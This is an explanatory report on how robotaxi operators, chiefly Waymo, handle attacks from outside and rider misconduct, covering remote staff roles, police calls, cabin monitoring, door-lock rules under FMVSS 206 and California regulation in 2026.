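# Robotaxis under attack or misused by riders: locked doors, calls to the police, and the operator's liability

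## What is a robotaxi, and who stands in for the driver when trouble starts?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver on board. A rider orders one through a phone app, gets in and presses a button to start the trip. The sensors, computers and software that do the driving make up the automated driving system. In this report, "operator" means the company that runs the service, including the staff who help cars and riders remotely.

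The largest American operator is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and is still owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Robotaxi service in the United States began in December 2018, when Waymo launched in Phoenix. A 2026 Pew Research Center poll found that 5% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car and 71% would feel uncomfortable in one, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*.

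### Operators and scale in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Growth then slowed, and in November the company still put its traffic at more than half a million trips a week (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo had said it was on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026.

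California probably supplies well over half of those rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data that operators file with the state and finds about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, Waymo's busiest month in the state. A software recall that Waymo filed after May 2026 covered 3,871 cars. Herger (2026), in the blog post *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for all the cities listed there add up to at least 3,600, which is roughly consistent with the recall figure. The cars are electric Jaguars and a newer van, the Ojai. Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, reports that any rider in San Francisco, Los Angeles or Phoenix could get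 an Ojai from August.

The American companies Zoox and Tesla also run robotaxis. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel. In July 2026 federal regulators gave it the first exemption that allows paid rides in such a vehicle, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). It began serving the Las Vegas airport in September (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). Tesla's robotaxis include the Cybercab, a two-door car without pedals or a steering wheel. By early December the Cybercab carried riders in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on December 10. Tesla reports 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo, but did not make clear whether its total includes miles under human supervision (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have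 Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Outside the United States, the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide run paid services, according to the electric-vehicle site EVMagz.

Robotaxi services are small compared with ordinary ride-hailing. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber counted 13.5 billion trips, including deliveries. But robotaxis give enough rides that operators have to deal with rare problems routinely. At half a million rides a week, a problem that affects one ride in 100,000 happens five times a week.

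### Who does the driver's other jobs

A taxi driver does more than drive. If a stranger starts kicking the door, the driver pulls away. If a passenger turns violent, the driver stops and orders the passenger out, calls the police, or does both. One person sees the problem, decides what to do and acts, usually within seconds and at some risk to themselves.

In a robotaxi, software, several groups of remote staff and the riders share those jobs. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), gives the fullest public account of who does what. The CPUC licenses passenger service in driverless cars, and the filing includes Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan, in which a driverless taxi operator tells the CPUC how it protects riders. The table sorts the plan's contents by the job a human driver would have done.

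| The driver's job | Who or what does it in a Waymo |
|---|---|
| Drive away from danger | The automated driving system, with information and suggestions from remote assistance |
| Stop and let someone out | The driving system, after a rider presses "Pull over" or rider support ends the trip |
| Lock the doors against a stranger | The rider, with a "Lock Door" button on the cabin screen |
| Warn a stranger off | Recorded messages through outside speakers, and the horn, which riders can also sound |
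| Keep an eye on the passengers | Cabin cameras and rider support |
| Put a passenger out | Rider support can end the trip, but nobody is there to make the passenger leave |
| Call the police | Rider support, other remote staff or the rider |
| Talk to the police on arrival | The event response team, through the car's speakers or by phone |
| Deal with a car that cannot go on | Roadside assistance or a towing company |

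Remote assistance staff do not normally steer the car. When the driving system meets a scene it cannot interpret, it sends them a request. They look through the car's cameras and send back information or a suggested route, and the software goes on driving. Waymo says the delay is a matter of seconds and that in most cases the car can proceed on its own anyway. The exception is the event response team, which handles serious incidents. Its members can move a car remotely in very limited circumstances, such as getting it out of a freeway lane onto the shoulder, but only at very low speed over a very short distance, so they cannot use remote control to speed away from an attacker.

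These requests are common. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. Riders experience fewer than that, because nearly half the miles Waymo drove in the state carried no rider. There were 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles and the average ride was 4.25 miles long, so if the stops were evenly spread, roughly one ride in fifty included one. Almost all of these stops presumably had routine causes, such as a blocked lane or a confusing set of cones.

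When the driving system cannot continue, it falls back on what engineers and regulators call a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop. This is clearly right when a sensor fails on a quiet street. But an attacker wants the car to stay still, and a human driver's instinct would be to drive away. People outside can also stop the car by standing in front of it or tampering with its sensors.

Riders deal with rider support, whose agents work around the clock. Anyone in the car, not just the person who booked the ride, can reach an agent with a button on the cabin screen. Agents can also start a conversation through the cabin speakers, end a trip, or call 911. Waymo reports that they typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. That is slow for a rider whose window is being broken, which may be why the app also lets riders call 911 directly.

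The event response team sits above rider support. Its members are trained in all the remote jobs and are responsible for speaking to police and firefighters. An officer at the scene can hear them through the car's speakers or reach them by scanning a code on the window. The team can also authorize the police to switch the car to manual mode and drive it. Only roadside assistance staff come in person. They retrieve cars, for example after a collision, and do not act as guards.

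Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, compared the cameras in a robotaxi's cabin to a taxi driver's rearview mirror in an interview that Michigan Public carried. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, said a robotaxi differs because a car with no other person in it feels private. A taxi driver who sees something odd in the mirror can also turn round and ask about it, and already knows the street, the time and the mood that evening, whereas a remote agent has to piece the situation together from camera images and a voice over a speaker.

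All of this comes from Waymo's own account of its arrangements, which it wrote to win a regulator's approval. The account is good evidence of who does which job, but weaker evidence of how well people do those jobs under pressure. Other operators may divide the work differently.

### Attack from outside and misconduct by riders

These staff handle two kinds of trouble, and the operator's position is almost opposite in each. The first is an attack from outside, in which people in the street block the car, damage it or try to get in while riders are inside. The second is misconduct by riders, who damage the car, endanger themselves or others, or appear to commit a crime. Waymo's safety plan covers potentially criminal behavior by a rider under "Assaults and Harassment" and hostile people outside under "Unsafe Scenarios Outside of the Vehicle", alongside sudden road closures and natural disasters.

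When someone outside attacks the car, the operator and the rider both want it to get away or, failing that, for help to come fast, though they may disagree afterwards about whether the operator did enough. When a rider misbehaves, the operator may act against its own customer. It ends the trip, calls 911, cooperates with any police request and may close the account. It does so because other road users or another passenger may be in danger, and because the car is its property. But the rider now has interests that the operator does not share, such as leaving before the police arrive.

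The same tools therefore work differently depending on whether the danger comes from outside the car or from a rider. Stopping the car exposes riders to an attacker outside, but it is the standard response when a rider behaves dangerously. Cabin footage helps staff look after a rider during an attack, and it may become evidence against a rider who causes the danger.

Some events belong to both kinds. If one passenger assaults another, the operator has to protect one rider and act against the other, even though both are in the same car and use the same doors. Staff also do not always know at first which kind of event they are dealing with. A report of gunfire involving a Waymo could mean that someone is shooting at the car or from it.

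### Three meanings of "locked in"

News reports often describe riders in these incidents as "locked in" or "trapped". The words cover three quite different states of affairs.

- **The doors will not open from the inside.** The rider pulls the handle or presses the button and stays shut in. This is confinement in the plain physical sense, and whether it can happen depends on the design of the doors and on what software or remote staff can do to them.
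- **The car will not move while danger waits outside.** The doors work, but a rider who opens one steps out toward the attacker. Riders of stationary robotaxis were in this position several times in 2026. A locked door is then what the rider wants, and what is missing is the driver who would have pulled away.
- **A false explanation persuades the riders to stay.** The doors work and nobody outside threatens them. They remain because staff have given them an untrue reason to wait.

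The third is the least obvious, and it is central to the 2026 case of two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California. Waymo disabled their car and contacted the police, who arrived to find them still inside. A police spokesperson told NPR, in a report that Michigan Public published, that "the occupants had every right to exit the vehicle before police arrival". That rebuts a charge of locking the doors, but a right to leave may be of little use to someone who has been misled about why the car has stopped.

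Each situation raises a different legal question. When the doors will not open, the first issue is the vehicle's design. When the car stands still among attackers, the issue is the operator's duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable, or sometimes greater, care to prevent harm to someone. The false explanation raises the question of false imprisonment, the civil wrong of intentionally confining someone without consent or legal justification.

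### Who regulates robotaxis

Oversight in California falls to three agencies, one federal and two belonging to the state.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, deals with the car as a product. Companies such as Waymo file recalls with it, and it granted Zoox the exemption for a vehicle without manual controls.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that let driverless cars operate on the state's public roads. It approves the areas, road types and conditions in which they may operate, and it can withdraw that permission. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Days earlier, three of them had entered a construction closure on US 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the freeway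 operations an imminent hazard to public safety, Popa reports.

The CPUC decides whether the company may carry passengers. An operator planning a service change that materially affects its Passenger Safety Plan must submit an updated plan for approval. The DMV and the CPUC can grant their permissions months apart. The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory, including San Diego and Sacramento, on November 21, 2025. Waymo sent the CPUC its revised plan on January 28, 2026, and the agency's approval came in mid-August, according to Hubbard.

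Because of this division, the agency responsible for a rider's problem depends on what went wrong. A door that fails to open is primarily a matter for NHTSA, and a car that drives badly around people or emergency vehicles is one for the DMV. The CPUC comes closest to overseeing what remote staff tell riders and when they call the police on them, because the operator sets out those practices in its Passenger Safety Plan.

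## How does the operator decide whether to drive on, stop, speak or call the police?

Waymo publicly describes how it makes these decisions in Part VI of its January 2026 Passenger Safety Plan, "Responding to Adverse Events". Waymo wrote this part for a regulator rather than as a manual for staff, but it works as a rough decision procedure. Something triggers an alert, someone looks at the scene, and certain actions are then available. The procedure is firmest when a rider may be committing a crime, in which case staff end the trip and call 911. Most of the steps are optional when people outside threaten the riders.

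### How an incident reaches the staff

Some alerts come from the car. If the onboard software detects a possible collision or another interruption, it immediately notifies one or more of remote assistance, rider support and the event response team. It can also prompt rider support to talk to the rider, for example when a rider has not buckled a seat belt. Other alerts come from riders, who can press the support button, call or send a chat message. In some situations the cabin screen shows a prompt for riders to say whether they urgently need help, which Waymo lists among the updates in the 2026 plan. Staff may also notice a problem themselves.

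The rider support agent sees the trip's live status. Remote assistance and event response staff can look at the car's camera feeds and other signals. After a collision or similar event, staff first ask whether anyone is hurt and call 911 if someone needs medical help. They then work out why the car stopped and help the driving system get moving again, perhaps by suggesting a multi-point turn or a way around an obstruction. If the car cannot continue, they can order another one for the riders.

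Agents can turn to an escalation lead or pass a serious case to the event response team. Every contact with rider support creates a case record, which Waymo keeps under CPUC rules. In a dispute, those records could show what staff knew and when.

The table sets out the situations in which the plan provides for calling the police or an ambulance, apart from collisions.

| Situation | What starts the response | What the car does | Call for help |
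|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent crime by a rider | Rider support receives an alert or observes the conduct | Pulls over at a safe place after staff end the trip | Staff call 911 |
| Hostile people outside | The car signals for support or a rider asks for help | Keeps away or turns around, if it has room | Staff may request police |
| Tampering with outside sensors | Software detects the tampering | Stops, or stays stopped, until it is safe to proceed | Staff may report the rider to police |
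| Medical emergency | Rider support receives an alert or observes the rider's condition | Not specified | Staff call 911 if the rider needs emergency services |

### When a rider appears to commit a crime

Under Waymo's rule for riders, a rider support agent who learns of or observes "potentially criminal behavior by a rider" during a trip ends the trip so that the car can pull over at a safe location, and calls 911.

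When an agent ends a trip, the driving system chooses a place to pull over the same way it does for an ordinary drop-off. It weighs the safety of riders and other road users against parking law, congestion and the available curb space. The car may therefore travel some distance before stopping.

For a suspected crime, the plan sets no condition on calling 911 and includes no step for the agent to warn the rider, ask what is going on or consult a supervisor first. For a medical event, by contrast, the agent must judge whether the rider needs emergency services. A taxi driver who saw a passenger scratching the seat with a key would probably tell the passenger to stop, but the plan, read literally, has the agent end the trip and call the police.

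An agent may be unable to tell from a camera image whether a gun is real, and such a rule saves time when it is. It also gives agents less room to report some riders and excuse others for the same conduct. But it treats minor offenses like violent ones, and it gives riders no chance to explain before the call if the agent has misread their conduct.

### When the danger is outside

Waymo first tries to avoid danger outside the car. When one car meets an unplanned road closure, the company can route the rest of the fleet away from it. It may also reduce the number of cars near an event such as a parade, and some public safety agencies quickly tell it which places to avoid. These measures mostly protect later riders and do little for the people in the first car to meet a hostile crowd.

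That car has to rely on its own driving. Waymo designed the driving system to detect emergency scenes from far enough away to turn around, and to detect crowds in the road. Both abilities help most while the car still has space around it. Once people have surrounded it, the car can rely only on sound and outside help.

Staff can choose recorded messages to play through the outside speakers, and the car can play some of them on its own. The mildest is a request for room: "I'm planning to move but need more space. Can you back up please?" A stronger one is a warning to stop because the authorities are coming. Riders can also sound the horn. Waymo limits how often they can use it to find a car at pickup, to avoid annoying bystanders, but does not make clear whether the same limit applies to a rider under attack.

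The car can meanwhile signal to staff trained in incident response, who may ask for police or medical help "as may be needed". The wording is probably loose because the plan's category of unsafe scenarios outside the vehicle is very wide, and nobody would want an automatic 911 call for every closed street. But the plan has no firmer rule for the narrower case of a stranger trying to get into an occupied car. As the plan is written, a police call is more certain when a rider is suspected of a minor offense than when a stranger tries to break in.

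### When someone tampers with the sensors

If software detects that someone has manipulated the car's outside sensors, its security controls bring the car to a safe stop or keep it stopped until it is safe to proceed. Rider support receives an alert. The precaution makes sense because a jacket thrown over a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could hide a pedestrian from the driving system.

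Waymo wrote this procedure with riders in mind. It begins with an instruction to riders not to touch the sensors, the gear shift or the steering wheel. A rider who does may lose the trip or the account, or be reported to the police. But an attacker in the street can reach the outside sensors much more easily than a rider can. If an attacker tampered with them, the same response would immobilize a car whose riders had done nothing wrong. Staff could presumably see from the cameras who was responsible, but the plan has no separate steps for tampering by an outsider.

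Suppose one man stands in front of an occupied car, blocking its way, while another triggers the security stop by pulling at a sensor on its side. Staff can play a warning, talk to the riders and call the police, but the plan gives them no way to order the car to leave.

### Why the car holds still and staff cannot drive it away

A Waymo car stays still when a person is close because it must not hit anyone in its path, whatever that person intends. Waymo does not state this rule explicitly, but it follows from other parts of the plan. The driving system detects crowds to avoid hitting them, and Waymo uses a recorded message to ask people to back up because the car needs more space before it can move.

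A human driver under attack can creep forward, expecting people to step aside, or even risk injuring an attacker to protect the passengers, and answer for that choice afterwards. To give a robotaxi the same option, the operator would have to write a rule in advance for when a car may push into people. The software would also have to tell an attacker from a protester, a drunk pedestrian or a police officer. A mistake in that rule could recur in every car running the software. Holding still avoids the problem, but it lets anyone keep the car from leaving by standing in front of it.

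Remote assistance staff cannot get around this because they do not steer the car. The event response team can move it, but only within the narrow speed and distance limits described earlier, for which Waymo publishes no figures. Waymo's one example, clearing a freeway lane, is now largely moot. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide in November after California's ban.

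The wording may allow an agent to move a car a few feet away from trouble on a city street, though people on foot could easily keep up with it.

Waymo does not explain the limits in the plan, but one likely reason is delay. Someone steering remotely would be reacting to a slightly old picture, and a car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 18 feet in half a second. The connection might also drop while people are close to the car, but low speed makes these problems manageable.

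### Instructions from police, and the November 2026 recalls

Police officers at an incident may want the car to stay or to move, and a recall raised doubts about how reliably Waymo's cars followed officers' signals. It was one of two recalls that Waymo filed with federal regulators on November 19, both concerning its driving software. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts each at 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet.

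One recall covers intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished the software update on November 6, before it filed the recall.

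The recall has only limited relevance to attacks and misconduct, because it deals with gestures to traffic, not with what riders ask for or when rider support calls 911. It matters once officers reach the scene, because a car that loses track of an officer's signal may start moving when people nearby expect it to stay still. For officers at a stopped Waymo, getting the event response team's permission to drive the car manually is more dependable than signalling to it.

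The other recall concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. According to Rivers, recall documents list eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, all without collisions or injuries. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until it has a permanent remedy. These incidents weaken the case for avoidance as the first line of protection, because Waymo uses unplanned closures as its example of how it steers the fleet away from danger.

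### What staff can see and hear in the cabin

Waymo says it may use its cabin cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost items, help in an emergency, check that riders follow the rules and improve its products. Checking the rules is a way for Waymo to supervise riders as well as protect them.

The plan does not specify when an agent may watch the cabin live. Internet Info Agency (2026), a secondary source, cites Waymo as saying that customer support staff may review recorded footage in certain circumstances and can watch live in emergencies. The report does not explain what counts as an emergency. It also cites Waymo as saying that it uses the cameras to determine whether passengers are adults, but does not use facial recognition or other biometric technology.

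An emergency-only rule would also fit poorly with the plan, under which an agent may act on a crime or medical event that the agent "observes". Someone must therefore sometimes be looking before anyone has declared an emergency, perhaps because the agent opened the feed for another reason, such as an unfastened seat belt, or because software flagged something.

Less is public about sound. The plan does not mention microphones, but it describes a two-way communication system in the car, so the cabin must have a microphone that works during a call with rider support. The plan does not specify whether Waymo records sound at other times.

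It is also unclear whether software or a person first flags a suspected crime. Software does flag unfastened seat belts, tampering with sensors and items that riders leave behind. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the letter approving the plan, refers to "in-vehicle detection and intervention" measures for children riding alone, but does not specify who or what does the detecting. A promise not to use facial recognition does not rule out detection by software, which can estimate a passenger's age or pick out an object shaped like a gun without identifying anyone.

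Waymo might want automatic flags because it has so many cabins to monitor. If it gives 500,000 rides a week and each lasts about 15 minutes, an average of roughly 750 cars have riders in them at any moment. People could watch them all, but this would take a large staff around the clock, and most journeys are uneventful. Agents probably look at a particular cabin because something has prompted them to.

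The plan treats an agent alerted by software the same as one responding to a passenger, although the difference affects how much weight the agent's judgment deserves. An agent who opens a feed because software has reported a weapon is already looking for one, and may be quicker to mistake a toy for a gun. An agent responding to a frightened passenger can question that passenger as a witness.

### What the procedure leaves undefined

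The biggest gap is the threshold for calling the police on a rider. Conduct can be "potentially criminal" because the agent is unsure what the rider did, or unsure whether it would be a crime. Waymo doesn't specify how confident the agent must be about what the rider did, or how serious the suspected crime must be. The phrase covers both a stabbing and a passenger who appears to be holding a small bag of drugs.

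Waymo also does not promise to tell riders why their trip has ended, that the police are coming or that they are free to leave. The cabin screen shows instructions when a trip is interrupted, but the plan does not give the wording used when a crime is suspected. This gap mattered in San Mateo, where staff gave two teenage riders a false reason for the stop.

The CPUC requires a company's plan to explain how passengers can contact the company during a ride and how it will ensure that they receive "a timely and complete response". A false explanation probably wouldn't count as complete, but the requirement covers passengers who contact the company and may not apply when staff start the conversation. Waymo's plan mostly addresses timeliness, giving a typical answering time of 60 seconds for calls and chats. It sets no comparable target for how quickly staff must call 911.

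The plan does not require an agent to keep talking to the riders while they wait for police. It also does not limit how long the car stays at the curb or prescribe what the agent tells the 911 dispatcher. An officer might approach a car very differently after hearing "a passenger has a gun" than after hearing "our camera shows something that could be a toy". A good procedure would require the agent to explain how the company knows what it is reporting.

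Waymo may well have internal instructions on all these points. Public filings are normally less detailed than training manuals, and some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of how staff respond could help an attacker. But the lack of public detail means riders cannot know in advance what conduct will lead to a police call, and outsiders cannot check whether agents followed the company's rules.

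### What the CPUC approved

CPUC staff approved the plan on August 14, 2026, together with a supplement that Waymo submitted on May 15 (Advice Letter 0004-A). The supplement answered staff's May 1 request for details on how Waymo prevents children from riding alone and how it protects riders during major operational disruptions. The CPUC found the answers responsive. The January plan with its May supplement therefore appears to be the current version.

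In the supplement, Waymo described what it does after identifying an unaccompanied minor, its incident response teams, and how it communicates with riders during disruptions. The CPUC's summary of the request and the reply does not mention the threshold for reporting a suspected crime.

The public comments did not raise it either. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab advisory committee filed the only two protests. They worried about blocked streets and trolley tracks, harm to the taxi trade and the lack of local control. Staff ruled that these were broader policy matters outside the scope of the review. Waymo had pointed out in its reply that neither protest disputed that the safety plan was adequate.

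To approve the plan, staff checked only whether it was complete under the CPUC's list of required contents. Companies must describe how they will respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the car, including hostile individuals, but the list sets no standard for the response. A separate item on preventing and responding to assault and harassment applies only to companies that want to offer shared rides. Staff did not have to decide whether the rule on calling 911 is a good one, so their approval is weak evidence that it is. They referred wider policy questions to an open rulemaking, where the CPUC can change the requirements for every operator.

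### How other operators compare

No other active company had put a comparable plan through this process by early 2026. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, last updated on February 25, lists filings from only Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' now-defunct robotaxi company. It lists none from Zoox or Tesla. Companies must file only if they want to charge for driverless rides in California, so the requirement does not cover the services that Chinese operators run abroad.

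Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) covers what happens once officers arrive. It advises emergency responders to assume that anyone in the vehicle is a rider and should not be treated as the company's representative. Officers should instead call a Zoox number or use the two-way audio system on the outside of the doors to reach a remote operator. Waymo similarly directs officers to its event response team. Zoox is more explicit that riders do not answer for the vehicle, which is useful when an officer's first instinct is to question whoever is inside. The instruction offers less protection to a rider suspected of a crime, since officers will want to speak to that person anyway.

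Zoox says its support staff may in some circumstances already be at the scene when responders arrive. Staff who got there in time could talk to riders and officers in person.

The vehicle's shape may also matter during an attack. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), the vehicle's front and rear are identical, and it can reverse direction without turning around. If people block one end and the road behind is clear, it could drive off the other way. A Jaguar can back up too, but it would eventually have to turn around to drive away normally. Neither vehicle has an obvious way out if people stand at both ends.

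## Can riders always open the doors from the inside?

Waymo says riders can open the doors from the inside in normal use, and the San Mateo police said the two teenagers were free to leave. But federal law does not guarantee that an inside handle will work, and Waymo's emergency guide to its Jaguars is not entirely clear about what happens to the doors when a car loses power.

### Locks, latches and handles

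A car door has a latch, which holds it shut, and a lock, which stops a handle from releasing the latch. The lock can act on only one handle. If it disconnects only the outside one, a stranger cannot get in but a rider can still get out.

Jones (1987) describes a typical child lock in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA's chief counsel to Jaguar. A small lever on the edge of a rear door disables the inside handle but not the outside one. A passenger cannot reach the lever while the door is closed, and so cannot undo the lock from the seat.

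Electronic latches can also fail when they lose power. In many newer cars, the handle or button has no mechanical link to the latch and only sends a signal to release it, so without power the occupant needs a mechanical backup. In the front doors of a Tesla, for example, the backup is a lever beside the window switches, which passengers may not know about (Kovac, 2026, *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*).

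Software also controls a robotaxi's door locks. Waymo riders unlock the car through the app or by walking up to it with their phone. The Jaguar then releases its outside handles, which otherwise lie flush with the body, while the Ojai activates a door button. Flush handles help keep intruders out. When a teenager stopped a Waymo in downtown Phoenix and tried to open it, the handles stayed locked and flush, Waymo's Vishay Nihalani explained in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Caught on camera*.

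### How to leave a Waymo

Waymo's safety plan gives the same steps for getting out of a moving Jaguar or Ojai:

1. The rider presses "Pull over" on the cabin screen or in the app.
2. The car confirms the request with a sound and a message on the screen, then looks for a safe place to stop. The rider can still cancel.
3. Once the car has stopped, the rider checks for traffic. If the car detects a cyclist or another road user approaching the door, it shows and sounds a warning.
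4. The rider opens the door.

The plan explains how the outside handles and buttons let riders in, but its instructions for getting out do not explain the inside controls or mention an emergency release. It also does not cover what happens if a rider pulls the handle while the car is moving. A Waymo will not drive itself with a door open, so the car would presumably stop if the door opened.

If the car has already stopped, the rider can go straight to checking for traffic. However, Waymo's general advice, in a May 2024 version of its help page on roadside assistance, was to stay in the car with seat belts fastened if a trip stopped unexpectedly. After a collision, it made an exception for "an urgent need to exit". This is good advice for a breakdown in traffic, but a rider who followed it literally during an attack or a fire could take longer to escape.

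Riders who see trouble at the curb on arrival can also press a "Pull ahead" button, which sends the car to the next suitable stopping place. This lets them get away without opening a door if the road ahead is clear.

Waymo's published instructions for a car without power are for rescuers. Its *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers the Jaguar, tells firefighters to open the hood, the trunk and all the doors before they cut the 12-volt supply, which runs the car's ordinary electrical equipment. This sequence suggests that the doors may be harder to open afterwards, at least from outside. But Waymo also warns that the trunk latch is electrical and will not work without 12-volt power, and the guide has no such warning about the side doors. The inside handles may therefore have a mechanical link to the latches, although Waymo does not confirm this.

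Waymo publishes a separate emergency guide for the Ojai. The safety plan, which covers riders of both vehicles, has no steps for getting out of an Ojai that has lost power.

### What remote staff can do to the doors

Waymo's staff can remotely unlock the doors and lower the windows of its Jaguars. They might do so to let riders talk to a police officer during a traffic stop, or to let firefighters in. Waymo asks emergency responders who call its hotline to identify themselves, their agency and the vehicle. This gives some protection against impostors but takes time.

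Neither the guide nor the safety plan makes clear whether staff can also lock the doors. Riders can lock them with a button on the cabin screen, so the car evidently accepts an electronic lock command, which staff may be able to send too.

The documents also do not make clear whether staff can override the inside handle. If a cable or rod connects the handle to the latch, a remote command could not disable the handle unless the car also had an electric child lock or similar device. If the handle only sends an electronic signal, software could in principle block that signal. The answer would matter in any dispute about whether a locked door legally amounted to confinement.

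Riders have complained of being shut in. Besides the Los Angeles case in its headline, InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude’: L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped’ Inside a Waymo* describes a ride on which a passenger said the doors opened only after she threatened to criticize the service on social media. Waymo replied that the riders had pressed "Pull over", could have left safely at any time, and had not needed rider support to unlock the door remotely. These accounts are hard to reconcile without the car's records. Perhaps the doors worked but the riders did not know how to open them, because a locked rear door in an American car usually needs more than a single pull.

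### What the federal door standard requires

That need for more than one pull comes from Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 206 (FMVSS 206), which covers door locks, latches and hinges. It is meant to keep people from being thrown out of a vehicle in a crash. For example, a main door latch must withstand a force of 11,000 newtons, about the weight of a small car.

NHTSA's *Standard No. 206; Door locks and door retention components* (2010) sets different lock rules for front and rear doors. Every door must have a lock that disables the outside handle and that someone can release from inside the vehicle. A front door may unlock and open with one pull of the inside handle. Each rear side door must also have a lock that disables the inside handle, so the occupant has to unlock the door and operate the handle as separate actions.

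In a 2008 letter, NHTSA confirmed that a "double pull" handle, which unlocks the door on the first pull and opens it on the second, meets this rule. A handle that does both in a single pull does not comply. In a 2009 letter about emergency levers in ambulances and fire trucks, NHTSA explained that the rule is meant to prevent people from opening a rear door by accident and falling out. It wanted the separate actions to show that the person definitely intended to leave.

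The rule makes sense in a family car with children in the back, but it is less helpful in a robotaxi, where most riders sit in the back of an unfamiliar car. A frightened rider who pulls the handle once and finds the door still shut could easily conclude that they are locked in. Waymo's guide does not specify whether its Jaguars use a double pull, but if they do, a plain label beside the handle would help.

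The standard does not require a working inside handle. In an undated letter, NHTSA said that rear doors need no inside handle, citing its 1974 answer to a question about removing the handles from vehicles for the City of Philadelphia. Jones approved child locks on similar grounds, because the standard "specifies no performance requirements for occupant egress". NHTSA has since rewritten the lock rules to require an inside lock release on every door. But the current wording does not forbid child locks that disable the inside handle, so a passenger who can release the lock may still be unable to open the door.

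The requirement is also worded for cars with a driver. The release for a rear lock must be within easy reach of either the driver or the person sitting next to the door. A manufacturer could therefore comply by putting the release where only the driver can reach it, which is little use to riders when the driver's seat is empty.

A recent amendment did not change any of this. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Quietly Deletes Old Door Lock Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA removed a paragraph on rear locks, effective July 6, 2026. NHTSA explained in its proposal that it had meant to delete the paragraph in 2007, when it wrote the current rule.

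### Vehicles without driver controls, including Zoox and the Cybercab

FMVSS 206 also applies to passenger vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. It used to define front and rear doors by their position relative to the driver's seat, which these vehicles don't have. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) replaced that reference point with the front row of passenger seats. The agency limited its work to conventional forward-facing seats and said other layouts needed more research.

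Tesla's two-door Cybercab has a single row of seats, so its doors should count as front doors. The standard would then allow a locked door to open with one pull or one button press, and it would not require a backup in case the power fails.

The Zoox vehicle fits the definitions less well because its two benches face each other and either end can be the front. Under a literal reading of the rule, its doors would probably count as rear doors, since they are mostly behind the back of whichever bench is in front. Riders would then need one action to unlock them and another to open them. Zoox gives police and firefighters instructions for emergency access to the doors and occupants, but that is different from giving riders a release they can find and use themselves.

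### When electronic doors have failed

The strongest evidence that a door can trap people comes from privately owned Teslas. Bloomberg found at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents in which occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire, according to Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules After Deaths* (2026). In several cases, the occupants survived the crash but died or were seriously injured in the fire.

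A manual door release does not help someone who cannot find it. The owner of a 2022 Tesla Model 3 told NHTSA that the electronic door controls failed after a head-on collision and the car caught fire. The owner could not find the manual release, so they climbed into the back and escaped through a rear window, Kovac reports. A robotaxi rider is likely to know less about the car than its owner. Children may be even worse off. In September 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Tesla Model Y cars after complaints that children had become trapped inside.

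These failures show that an electronic door needs a backup that someone unfamiliar with the car can use in the dark, with smoke in the cabin and no instructions from the car. They do not establish how often a robotaxi door would fail. Waymo's Jaguars have different doors, and the Cybercab's may differ from those of Tesla's older models.

Federal rules do not yet specify where an emergency mechanical release must be or how clearly the manufacturer must label it. In late July 2026, NHTSA refused a Tesla Model 3 owner's request for a defect investigation but granted a separate petition to begin work on a rule for "a robust and obvious door egress system" in all vehicles. That petitioner wanted manual releases that are obvious to occupants and work even when a car's electrical system has failed completely.

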